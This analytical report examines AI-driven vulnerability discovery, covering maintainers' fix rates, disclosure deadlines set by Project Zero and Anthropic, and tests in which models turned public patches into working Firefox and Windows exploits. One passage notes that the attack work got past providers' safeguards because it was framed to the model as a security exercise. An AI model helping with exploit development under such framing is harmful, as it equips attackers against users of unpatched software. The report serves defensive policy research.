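Maintainers also seem to prioritize the more serious flaws. By 22 May, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, but only 22 (2%) of the other 1,066. Less serious flaws therefore make up a larger share of the backlog than of the reports, which makes the backlog less dangerous than its size suggests. But 455 severe flaws were still unpatched, some because maintainers lacked time. Several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

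### Fix rates in other programmes

Lbath and colleagues collected similar figures for other programmes, including Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Patch the Planet, a joint programme of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits.

| Programme | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
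| FuzzingBrain, to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

This comparison doesn't establish that finders should send a few selected reports instead of thousands, because the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Project Zero's vendors had months or years to respond before anyone counted the fixes, while Patch the Planet only began in June 2026. Patch the Planet also fits the explanation badly, because its engineers consult each project first, check every finding and write patches, yet maintainers have fixed about the same share of its reports as of the Anthropic reports that firms reviewed.

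The gap between Anthropic's two routes is easier to examine, because the same models found the flaws. The direct reports had, if anything, been waiting longer, so age doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic had sent 35% of them by 22 May, compared with 25% of the firm-reviewed ones. Severity probably explains much of it. In May, about 76% of the firm-reviewed reports described severe flaws, compared with 16% of the direct ones, which only Claude had rated. Direct reports may also include false positives, which nobody will patch. A firm's review may help too, but these figures can't show by how much.

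### Repair times that have not changed

Repairs mostly aren't taking longer so far, which suggests that maintainers are not overwhelmed everywhere. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to produce a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter has the highest median, 148 days, but its data cover only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

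Google's Chrome team has become slightly faster at fixing flaws that outsiders report. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that credit an AI system, the median was 16 to 26 days. AI-assisted reports may be easier to act on, or they may come from experienced teams that would write good reports without AI.

These figures don't rule out a growing backlog. They cover only flaws that somebody fixed, and a team can fix its most urgent flaws as quickly as ever while the others wait indefinitely. For example, by May maintainers had patched only 14% of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported, but the ones they patched took two weeks on average. The steady figures also come mostly from companies with paid security staff, so they are weak evidence about volunteers.

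### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with 12 launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used the launch to study what happens when large vendors get a much better tool for searching their own code.

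Mosk counted the flaws published each month in the products of the 12 partners and IBM, from six months before the launch to six months after it. The study compared these counts with those for 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms had barred from all its models since September 2025. If both groups' counts would have changed by the same percentage without access, the difference between their changes is the effect of access.

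The firms with access published about 120% more flaws than this comparison predicts. That is roughly 36 more per firm each month, compared with an earlier average of 29 in total. The number of published flaws that could do the most damage rose by about 150%. Mosk repeated the calculation as if the launch had happened a year earlier and found no effect, which makes it less likely that the two groups were already diverging.

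The size of the effect depends on the comparison. Against 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison covers just the first two months, when the effect was still growing, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. But the Chinese firms had weaker AI tools than their competitors elsewhere and are much smaller than the partners. For a large Western vendor that already uses a good public model, the gain from Mythos Preview may be well below 120%.

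About a third of the increase came from flaws the firms found themselves, which rose from about 4 a month to 32 at the average firm. Reports from outsiders also roughly tripled, so access to the model probably wasn't the only cause.

Mosk found no sign that the extra work slowed repairs. Relative to other vendors, those with access to the model fixed flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative at least as quickly as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, whose security teams had no access to the model, still shipped fixes for these firms' flaws within a median of one day of publication.

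Like the other repair times, these cover only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws by late May, while the 13 firms together published about 470 additional flaws a month. At that pace, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because about 50 partners contributed to the 10,000, but it is consistent with a large hidden backlog, as Mosk acknowledges.

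Vendors outside the programme may have had more to fix because of it. Once the programme began, outside researchers who had searched only the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, and roughly 2.5 times as many as before in other companies' products. Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. The share of the partners' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change, so this isn't evidence that attacks became rarer.

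### Agreeing on a pace

Finders can stop a maintainer's backlog from growing by sending reports no faster than the maintainer can fix the flaws. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Flaws that attackers are already using are exempt.

A steady pace also prevents sudden bursts of reports, which create long backlogs for projects with little spare capacity. If maintainers can fix ten flaws a week and normally receive nine, an extra batch of 45 takes 45 weeks to clear, compared with nine weeks if they normally receive five.

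The drawback is that holding back reports delays fixes. If a finder has 100 flaws in one project and reports five a month, the last five wait about 20 months. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, each of those five has about a 9% chance of rediscovery in that time, which many people would accept. At the illustrative rate of 20% a month, the chance is 99%. The disclosure deadline doesn't limit the wait, because it starts only when the finder sends the report.

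Pacing therefore works best when few others are likely to find the flaws and the finder sends the worst ones first. The finder could also tell the maintainer how many flaws are waiting and how serious they seem. A maintainer who knows 80 more are coming has a much better case when asking the project's users for money or help.

### Attaching a patch

When Anthropic's tools produce a candidate patch, Anthropic includes it with the report, labels where the patch came from, and offers to help finish it. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for AI-written patches with human review as moderate. Maintainers merged every Linux kernel patch that one AI agent submitted, but these patches adapted existing fixes to older kernel versions, which is easier than writing a new fix.

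How much a patch helps depends on how long it takes to check. If writing a fix takes w hours, checking a supplied patch takes c hours, and a share q of supplied patches is right, the maintainer saves qw − c hours per patch on average. Current models fixed 80 to 84% of the flaws in a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. At 80%, supplied patches save time on average if checking one takes less than four fifths of the time needed to write a fix. That is probably true for a patch that adds a missing length check, but less certain for one that changes how a program manages memory, because the maintainer may have to work out the whole problem again to judge it.

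The formula assumes that the maintainer spots every bad patch. In an older study of 4,080 security fixes written by people, about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. AI patches may be worse. The survey cites a test in which a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities, and a 2026 report from the software company 1Password whose title calls patches for complex flaws "fix-like artifacts with embedded defects". OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that patches partners' software, had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes, but that figure may leave out patches that only partly fix a flaw, because engineers undo a fix when it visibly breaks something.

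An AI system can check patches too, but one such checker agreed with a careful human reading in only 85% of cases. Lbath and colleagues found less evidence on checking patches than on any other task they studied.

### Paying for engineers

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program of the same name that gives each selected project one engineer for a week. The work starts with a conversation about what the project's maintainers need. Engineers then search the code with OpenAI's models, reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, correct the severity ratings, and develop patches and tests. The maintainers decide what to merge.

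Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports that in the programme's first week its engineers opened 64 public pull requests in 19 projects, and that maintainers had already merged 37. Some of the pull requests added tests or features instead of fixing flaws. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library for Python, wrote and merged their own fixes for eight privately reported issues within hours.

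Later, when the programme covered 72 codebases, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had merged 472 of those patches, or 70%, and the other 207 were still open. That is far better than the 12% in Leitschuh's unsolicited campaigns, which suggests that asking first and sending someone who can answer questions makes a difference. But two thirds of the issues still had no patch. Even paid specialists with the best tools found flaws much faster than they could repair them, at about 29 issues and 9 patches per project. Much of the remaining work presumably falls to the maintainers after the engineer's week is over.

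The programme could probably achieve more with the same engineers if they searched less and patched more. Lbath and colleagues similarly advise funders to pay for review and patches ahead of further findings, though they present this as their own deduction.

Some of the new funding for this purpose comes as computing credits. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. According to TNW (2026), the fund will support patching current flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and developing designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits can help produce more candidate patches, but they don't provide an income for the volunteers who have to review them.

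### Letting owners search their own code

Organisations fix flaws fastest when they find them in their own code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says these were patched faster than the flaws it reported to open-source projects mainly because businesses repair their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before.

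Software owners have an advantage that outsiders can't copy, because they control both the search for flaws and the fixes. A company can scan one component, fix what it finds and then scan the next. It doesn't have to agree an embargo with an outside finder, and its engineers know which bugs matter. That control also makes owners' figures look better than they should, because nobody outside knows how many findings a company has set aside, and a count of fixes doesn't show how many flaws are left.

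Ownership also does little to get flaws fixed without staff to do the work. wolfSSL, a company that maintains an open-source encryption library, says it fixes flaws an average of 36 hours after they are reported. A lone volunteer with the same scanner would mainly add to the list of flaws waiting to be fixed.

Having fewer flaws to fix would help such a volunteer more. In Faghani's model, some flaws never enter the queue because they disappear before anyone finds them, for instance when a programmer deletes or rewrites the code. In OpenSSH, a remote login program, one vendor used an AI model to help remove a fifth of the code that strangers could reach before logging in. Programming languages that prevent memory errors reduce the number of flaws in new code. Of the 15 measures that Lbath and colleagues graded, only the use of these languages had strong evidence behind it. As Google adopted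 them for Android, memory errors fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. That took six years and a large company's engineers, so switching languages will do little for the reports already waiting.

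## How long to wait before publishing

A disclosure deadline matters most when the vendor misses it, because the finder then publishes a flaw that attackers can use before users can fix it. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic announced much shorter deadlines, although maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### What a deadline does

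Suppose the person who found the image library's flaw tells its maintainer that the details will come out on day 90. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer, who will look careless if there is no fix by then. On day 90, companies that use the library learn about the flaw and can switch off image previews or move to a different library, but attackers also learn where to look. Publication gets people to install the fix if there is one. Otherwise, attackers can use the flaw until the maintainer finishes a fix, and many users have no good way to protect themselves in the meantime.

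A deadline does the most good when the finder never has to publish a flaw before the vendor fixes it, and Project Zero seldom has. But vendors respond to a deadline only if they believe the finder will enforce it, so a finder that never did would soon lose the benefit.

The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, worked for years without a patching deadline. When it set a six-month deadline in 2010, vendors still hadn't fixed about 120 of the flaws it had reported, some of them three years old, according to CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline*. It later shortened the deadline to 120 days. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* described the debate at the time over whether shorter deadlines would push vendors to invest in faster patching.

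Gorenc (2022), in *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, wrote that the change helped reduce vendors' repair times. The median repair time has stayed just inside the 120-day limit since 2016, which suggests that vendors plan around it. This isn't proof, because the programme chose 120 days after looking at how quickly vendors were already releasing patches.

### Why vendors take too long

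Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, built an economic model of this pressure. A body that acts in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a deadline T. The vendor knows the deadline and chooses the day t to release its patch. The vendor's cost C(t) falls as t gets later, because working faster is more expensive. The customers' losses from attacks, L(t, T), rise as t gets later, and they rise faster once the flaw is public.

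The vendor bears only a share s of its customers' losses L, for instance through lost sales, so it minimises its own cost C plus sL, while the total cost to everyone is C + L. Because s is usually well below 1, the vendor tends to release its patch later than would be best overall. The public body can't order the vendor to hurry, but it can shorten the time T before disclosure, which increases the losses a late patch causes customers and therefore the vendor's share of them. In some cases the vendor then releases the patch on the day of disclosure.

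Two extensions of the model are relevant to the recent changes. In the first, a longer deadline doesn't always lead to a better patch. In the second, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by turning off a feature. This makes the best deadline shorter, but users who can't protect themselves may end up worse off.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and other economists used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to estimate that publishing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws.

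This is the best measurement of how publication affects repair, but it is weaker evidence about deadlines than it seems. It covers what vendors do after a flaw becomes public, while a deadline is meant to get the flaw fixed before then. The records are also about twenty years old, so they predate the AI-generated reports that began to fill maintainers' queues.

### A thousand flaws

Suppose a finder reports 1,000 flaws, and each open flaw has the same chance of being fixed every day. If half of them are fixed within 45 days, then 1,000 × 2^(−t/45) are still open after t days.

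| Deadline | Flaws still open at the deadline | Median repair time needed to leave only 250 open |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 250 | 45 days |
| 60 days | 397 | 30 days |
| 45 days | 500 | 22.5 days |
| 30 days | 630 | 15 days |

Shortening the wait from 90 days to 30 means publishing 380 more flaws before they are fixed, unless developers speed up. They would have to work three times as fast to keep the number published unfixed at 250. Project Zero's vendors have done much better than the developers in this example, and the maintainers who received Anthropic's reports have done much worse.

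These extra exposures must be weighed against the risk that attackers find the flaw during the wait. The estimate from 2010 allows a comparison. In the example, an open flaw has a 1.5% chance of being fixed on any day. If publication makes repair two and a half times as fast, a flaw published without a fix stays open for another 26 days on average. One more day of secrecy therefore has a 1.5% chance of avoiding 26 days of public exposure, which reduces the expected exposure by about 0.4 days. If attackers already know of the flaw, however, waiting another day adds a day of exposure. Waiting is therefore better as long as the chance that they know is below 40%.

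If attackers find 20% of secret flaws a month, the chance that they have found a given flaw reaches 40% on about day 69. By that 40% threshold, a 90-day deadline is right if they find about 16% a month, and a 30-day deadline is right if they find 40%. These rates count only attackers. If one finder in ten is an attacker, a 30-day deadline makes sense only when half of all secret flaws are rediscovered by anyone within about four days. The Linux kernel's security team describes rediscovery at something like this speed, but nobody has shown it for most software.

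The calculation is biased in both directions. It favours early publication by treating a flaw known to one attacker as being as dangerous as one known to everyone. It also leaves out the main argument for a short deadline, which is the pressure it puts on vendors before it expires. If a 30-day limit led vendors to fix most flaws in 20 days, users would gain even if rediscovery were rare.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* uses a different model, with software vendors, their users and an attacker. In this model, disclosing a flaw by releasing an update can be the best policy only if attackers can search for unknown flaws with little effort. AI has made searching easier, so this result also points towards earlier disclosure, though disclosure in the model always comes with an update.

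### Project Zero's single deadline

Until November 2026, Project Zero waited 30 days after a timely fix before publishing the flaw's details. In the examples in its *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 83 became public on day 113.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a simpler rule, "Full X", on 13 November. Project Zero now publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. X started at 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

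At first, the new rule keeps a flaw secret for longer if the vendor fixes it quickly. The flaw fixed on day 47 now stays secret until day 90, 13 days longer than before. But the one fixed on day 83 becomes public a week after its fix instead of a month. Once X is 30, a vendor that wants to give its users two weeks to install an update will have 16 days to write and release it. Silvanovich accepts this because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so the extra month gave users little protection.

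Project Zero also dropped its 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way and its special rule for variants of known flaws. Google's separate seven-day deadline still applies to flaws that attackers are already using. Project Zero may publish early if others have revealed the details, and will if the vendor asks. It also expects to make rare exceptions like those it made for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws that no vendor could fix quickly.

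One reason for such a rigid rule is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Under the old policy, it often exchanged several messages with a vendor just to agree on whether a flaw was fixed, which is hard to decide for code that runs only on the vendor's servers. It will still track fixes and tell vendors when one has failed, but this no longer affects the publication date, so both sides can use software to manage the schedule.

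### Anthropic's two deadlines

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaced the company's 90-day deadline with 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others. The new deadlines apply only to flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027.

Anthropic also shortened two other periods. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. After a patch comes out, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 to publish full technical details.

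Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic is willing to negotiate its deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, so a severe flaw could stay secret for 44 days and a lesser one for 59. If attackers are already using a flaw, the deadline is seven days, which may be extended by seven more. The company will also agree on a longer schedule when a fix requires a change to an internet standard, or when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure.

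Like Project Zero, Anthropic gives rediscovery as a reason, and says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. Both organisations know how often their reports are duplicates, but neither published the rate. By the calculation above, whether 30 days is a good choice or a harmful one depends largely on that rate, so publishing it would help more than further argument.

The new deadlines may cover only a minority of Anthropic's reports. They don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its OSS Scanner service. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that the company didn't say which deadline applies to those findings. Most of Anthropic's reports so far went to maintainers without an outside firm's review. Unless Anthropic's own staff check such reports, maintainers won't know when or whether publication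 is due.

### Finders that wait longer

The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* still gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and allows extensions only in rare cases. If a vendor never replies, the programme may publish 15 business days after its first message. When a deadline passes without a fix or a good explanation, it publishes a limited advisory that tells users how to protect themselves. It also plans to publish a summary of its correspondence with vendors that won't fix a flaw, which should put more pressure on them without helping attackers.

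The vulnerability data company VulnCheck kept the same 120 days when it revised its policy in March 2026. The Zero Day Initiative may send protective filters to its parent company's customers when it notifies the vendor, and VulnCheck may give its own customers details of the flaw during the wait. A long wait is less dangerous for customers who pay for this help than for everyone else, and it makes the help more valuable, so neither company has a strong commercial reason to shorten it.

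Under its September 2025 policy, OpenAI doesn't commit to a publication date. It usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer, but it can go ahead without it if, for example, attackers are using the flaw, nobody responds, or the vendor hasn't made a proper effort. It may also pass the details to government cyber agencies and similar bodies.

| Finder | Standard deadline | Other cases |
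|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, 60 from February 2027, 30 from January 2028 | 7 days if attacks have begun |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days if severe, 45 otherwise | 14 more on request, 7 if attacks have begun |
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Can move the date either way |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 30, 60 or 90 days if the first patch was faulty |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | |
| OpenAI | None | Usually publishes with consent |

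OpenAI's approach is the easiest on volunteers, but by Arora and colleagues' reasoning it gives a company little reason to hurry. The fix rates so far show no benefit from a deadline. Maintainers had fixed about a quarter of the Anthropic reports that outside firms reviewed, and about the same share of the reports from OpenAI's Patch the Planet. This is a poor test, though, because Anthropic had let many of its deadlines pass without publishing.

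### Less time for severe flaws

Project Zero gives every flaw the same deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity determines how much damage a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. The simple model above also supports a uniform deadline. If a flaw is ten times as harmful, each day of exposure, secret or public, is ten times as bad, so the best time to publish stays the same.

Real attackers and vendors behave somewhat differently from those in the model. Attackers have more reason to look for the flaws that give them the most control, and the 2010 study found that vendors respond faster to severe flaws. Both are reasons to publish severe flaws sooner.

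Tiers also help an overloaded maintainer fix severe flaws first. Suppose a minor flaw arrives on day 0 and a severe one on day 10, and the maintainer can work on only one at a time. If every flaw has a 30-day deadline, the minor flaw is due on day 30 and the severe one on day 40, so a maintainer working to the deadlines would fix the minor one first. Under Anthropic's rules, the severe flaw is still due on day 40 but the minor one is due on day 45, so the severe one comes first.

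The disadvantage is that people disagree about severity. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a severe flaw as medium. Disputes also take time, which Project Zero wants to avoid.

The Zero Day Initiative sets tiered deadlines only for flaws that remain because a patch was faulty. A vendor gets 30 days for a critical flaw if attacks have begun or seem imminent, 60 for a critical or high-severity flaw if the first patch gives some protection, and 90 for the others. Gorenc introduced these shorter periods in 2022 because patches were getting worse. They also make sense because attackers can use a faulty patch to find the flaw it failed to fix.

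Tiered waiting periods seem worth the occasional argument for volunteers with long queues. A large company can sort its own queue and plan more easily around a single date.

### Companies, volunteers and the speed of change

Before changing its policy, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most flaws. Their main worry was that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still improving their processes. Some also feared that engineers would fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more severe ones reported by others. Another worry was that a vendor with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich gave these worries as the reasons for shortening the deadline in steps.

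The worry about priorities will grow as more finders choose their own deadlines. A maintainer who gets one flaw report from OpenAI and one from Anthropic has a reason to start with Anthropic's, even if the flaw OpenAI reported is worse. Finders who want attention might then shorten their deadlines just because others have.

Project Zero is giving its vendors, which are mostly large companies, almost 14 months' notice before the 30-day deadline begins. Anthropic gave about six weeks' notice, although it reports mainly to open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers with less time to spare.

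A shorter deadline helps only if developers can respond to it. Suppose 60 flaws reach a project at once and its maintainers can fix eight a week. They finish in 53 days, well within a 90-day deadline. A 30-day deadline would publish 26 of the flaws before they are fixed, and it wouldn't speed up any repairs if the maintainers already work as fast as they can. The 40% rule also changes for them, because it assumes that publication makes repair two and a half times as fast. If publication doesn't speed up repair at all, waiting is better until attackers are practically certain to know of the flaw, unless users can protect themselves without a patch.

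Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure on maintainers. It continues to supply patches and agree on a pace with them, and it offers eligible maintainers six months of Claude Ultra for free. These measures, particularly the agreed pace, will help some projects, but a subscription doesn't give volunteers more free time.

Popular open-source projects, however, may have the highest rediscovery rates and benefit most from a short wait before publishing. Anyone can run an AI model over their code, while most attackers can't see the source of a commercial product. This doesn't apply to obscure libraries that nobody else is searching.

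The open-source maintainer Madhavapeddy (2026), who had recently dealt with several security problems, wrote that AI agents can now produce an exploit from just the "rumour" of a bug, and asked what maintainers are supposed to do next. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that part of Madhavapeddy's answer is for projects to fix flaws and release the fixes faster. Madhavapeddy agrees with Project Zero and Anthropic about the danger, but asks for better release processes, which a deadline can encourage but can't provide by itself.

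If a rumour of a flaw is enough to help attackers find it, some of Project Zero's own openness is also risky. Since 2025, it has publicly named the vendor within a week of reporting a flaw. An attacker could infer that the vendor's products contain something to find. This hint is nearly worthless if the vendor has hundreds of products, but it could be quite useful if the vendor has only one small product.

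### Fixed dates and extensions

An automatic deadline applies equally to all vendors, and even a persuasive one can't get an extension. But it also means a flaw is published even when the fix is a day away. Something similar happened to Microsoft before Google introduced its grace period, and it can happen again now that Project Zero has removed that period.

A flaw is more likely to be published before it is fixed under a 30-day deadline, because many vendors release updates on a schedule. Microsoft releases its updates on the second Tuesday of each month, so they are 28 or 35 days apart, and a flaw reported the day after one release may have to wait 34 days for the next. Vendors always had at least two regular releases to aim for within 90 days. They have at most one within 30 days, so they will need more emergency updates or a faster schedule, as Project Zero presumably intends.

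In the example with 1,000 flaws, 630 were still unfixed on day 30. Applying Anthropic's 14-day extension to all of them would let maintainers fix about 120 more before publication. But Anthropic offers the extension only to maintainers who are making progress, and their fixes are more likely to be nearly done. Selective extensions should therefore prevent more harm per day of delay than a longer deadline for everyone.

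Handling extension requests takes time. A finder could reduce that time by granting one extension automatically when the maintainer posts a draft fix in the private discussion. Software could check for the draft, but it couldn't tell a serious attempt from a token one.

Vendors can also protect users before a patch is ready, for instance by temporarily disabling the faulty feature. Silvanovich expects more vendors to do this. Project Zero's fixed date may encourage it, because the vendor needs users to be safe by day 30 and doesn't have to persuade anyone that a temporary measure counts as a fix.

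### When hundreds of deadlines expire together

Anthropic has a backlog of severe flaws that it reported more than 90 days ago and has not published, though their deadlines have passed. In November, it began telling the maintainers that they have 30 more days. After those 30 days, it plans to publish the overdue reports on its dashboard under the policy that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Anthropic hasn't said how many severe flaws are open and overdue, but its dashboard allows a rough estimate. By its own count, the company had sent maintainers 467 firm-reviewed reports by 22 May and 1,862 by 2 November. If it sent them at an even pace, about 1,200 were more than 90 days old when it announced the change. In May, about 76% of firm-reviewed reports described severe flaws. At that rate, roughly 900 of the 1,200 would be severe. Maintainers had fixed 464 firm-reviewed flaws of any severity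 by November. Even if all those fixes were for these 900, more than 400 severe flaws would still be open and overdue. The number is lower if later reports were less severe, and Anthropic may already have published some flaws or extended their deadlines.

When a flaw's deadline passes, Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw. Many of the entries already public also identify the faulty function, and some give the line of code. An attacker could give each of 400 entries to a separate AI agent on the same day. If the agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, as GLM 5.3 did with browser flaws, one attempt per entry would produce about 50 exploits. The true number could be much higher or lower because the targets are different, but the attacker would need only a few.

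Defenders can't divide the work so easily. A company would have to find out which of the 400 flaws affect software it runs, and for most of them it would have no patch to install. Linux distributions would have to decide which flaws to repair themselves. Defenders would have less attention to give a severe flaw in a widely used program because hundreds of others would be announced at the same time.

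The shorter deadlines will also cause some bunching, even without the backlog. Severe flaws that Anthropic reported between 2 November and 31 December keep their 90-day deadlines, which fall between 31 January and 31 March. Those it reports from 1 January to 1 March have 30-day deadlines, which fall in the same two months. If the pace of reporting stays the same, deadlines will expire at about twice the usual rate during that period.

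Publishing nothing would avoid this danger but teach maintainers that the deadlines aren't serious. Anthropic could instead spread the overdue reports over several weeks, at perhaps ten a day, starting with flaws that other people have already found or that users can avoid by changing a setting. It could publish limited advisories first, as the Zero Day Initiative does, and leave out the function and line of code until there is a fix. Its policy already allows it to adjust deadlines in unusual circumstances. Spreading the reports out would give the last maintainers more time than the rules promise, but companies and distributions could deal with each day's flaws before the next ones arrived.

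## From published fix to working attack

When the image library's maintainer releases a corrected version, anyone can compare it with the old one. The only change may be a new line that checks the width stated in the file. Someone who knows the program can infer from that line that the old version didn't check the width, and roughly what kind of file would cause trouble. The maintainer can keep the advisory vague, but the fix still exposes the flaw because it has to change the faulty code.

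Until recently, few people could turn such a comparison into a working exploit, and it usually took them weeks. Monthly updates and gradual rollouts depended on that delay. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

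### Why open-source fixes are exposed first

Microsoft normally publishes its corrected programs and a short advisory on the same day, so users can install a fix as soon as attackers can study it. Attackers also have to work from compiled programs, which lack the names and structure that make source code readable.

Developers of an open-source project usually add a fix to a public code repository, then test it and include it in a later release. For the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from the public fix to the release was 19 days. The patch gap is usually counted from the release, so it doesn't include these days, when ordinary users can't protect themselves by updating because there is no update yet.

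Mozilla tries to make its security fixes hard to recognise. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it describes them as ordinary improvements. It also restricts access to the bug reports until most users have updated (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). These precautions work best against people, who have little time to search hundreds of harmless changes for one security fix.

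### Demonstrations on Firefox, Windows and React

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several Claude models 18 security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages. The models also received versions of the engine from before and after each fix, but not the advisories or the original bug reports. Mythos Preview produced a reproducer for 14 of the flaws and a working exploit for eight. It finished the first exploit in just under an hour and had all eight within about 12 hours, counting its fastest attempts. Mozilla had published the first of these fixes 18 days before releasing the corrected browser, so an attacker with the same model could have used the exploit for more than two weeks before any user could update.

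The test was easier than a real attack in two ways. The researchers picked out the security fixes in advance and told the models how severe each flaw was. They also ran the engine outside the full browser, without the browser's other protections. Anthropic's public models did much worse, even with their safeguards off. The best of them, Opus 4.8, wrote two exploits.

The same researchers then tested Mythos Preview on 21 Windows kernel patches, without source code. The model crashed the unpatched system with 18 of the flaws, and with eight of them it gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Those eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. An attacker would still need a way to run programs on the machine first. Even so, the result shows that keeping source code private no longer offers much protection against a strong model.

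Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a more realistic test against the complete browser, using GLM 5.3, the open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded. The team told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable version, and the model chose which flaws to exploit.

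GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The team allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, which the team presented to the model as a security exercise.

An attacker starting from nothing would pay more, since Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including an offline test environment and preliminary trials. The published fixes alone were also not enough to attack the most recent versions. Firefox's other defences held until the model also used a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla then fixed in Firefox 159. Spending a similar amount on Chrome produced no successful attack. The researchers don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a better model or better instructions might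 succeed.

In a smaller example, The Decoder reports that the security analyst Himanshu Anand studied the code changed by several security fixes for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and had a working exploit in 30 minutes with a language model's help. Experienced specialists used to need days for such work. This is a single self-reported case, and Anand has more than ten years of experience, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do. It does suggest that experts can work faster than the autonomous systems in the other tests.

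### What the attack records measure

Attack records don't yet show a comparable change. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added to its catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days of the CVE record. Their median delay before listing has stayed between 2 and 5 days since 2022. Each year, CISA listed 24 to 30% of these flaws on or before the day of the record, with no trend.

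Public exploit code took longer to appear in 2026, a median of 5 days after the CVE record, compared with 1 to 2 days between 2020 and 2025.

Mandiant, which Google owns, estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw fell to −7 days in 2025. This seems to contradict VulnCheck, which finds no lasting rise in the share of flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of disclosure.

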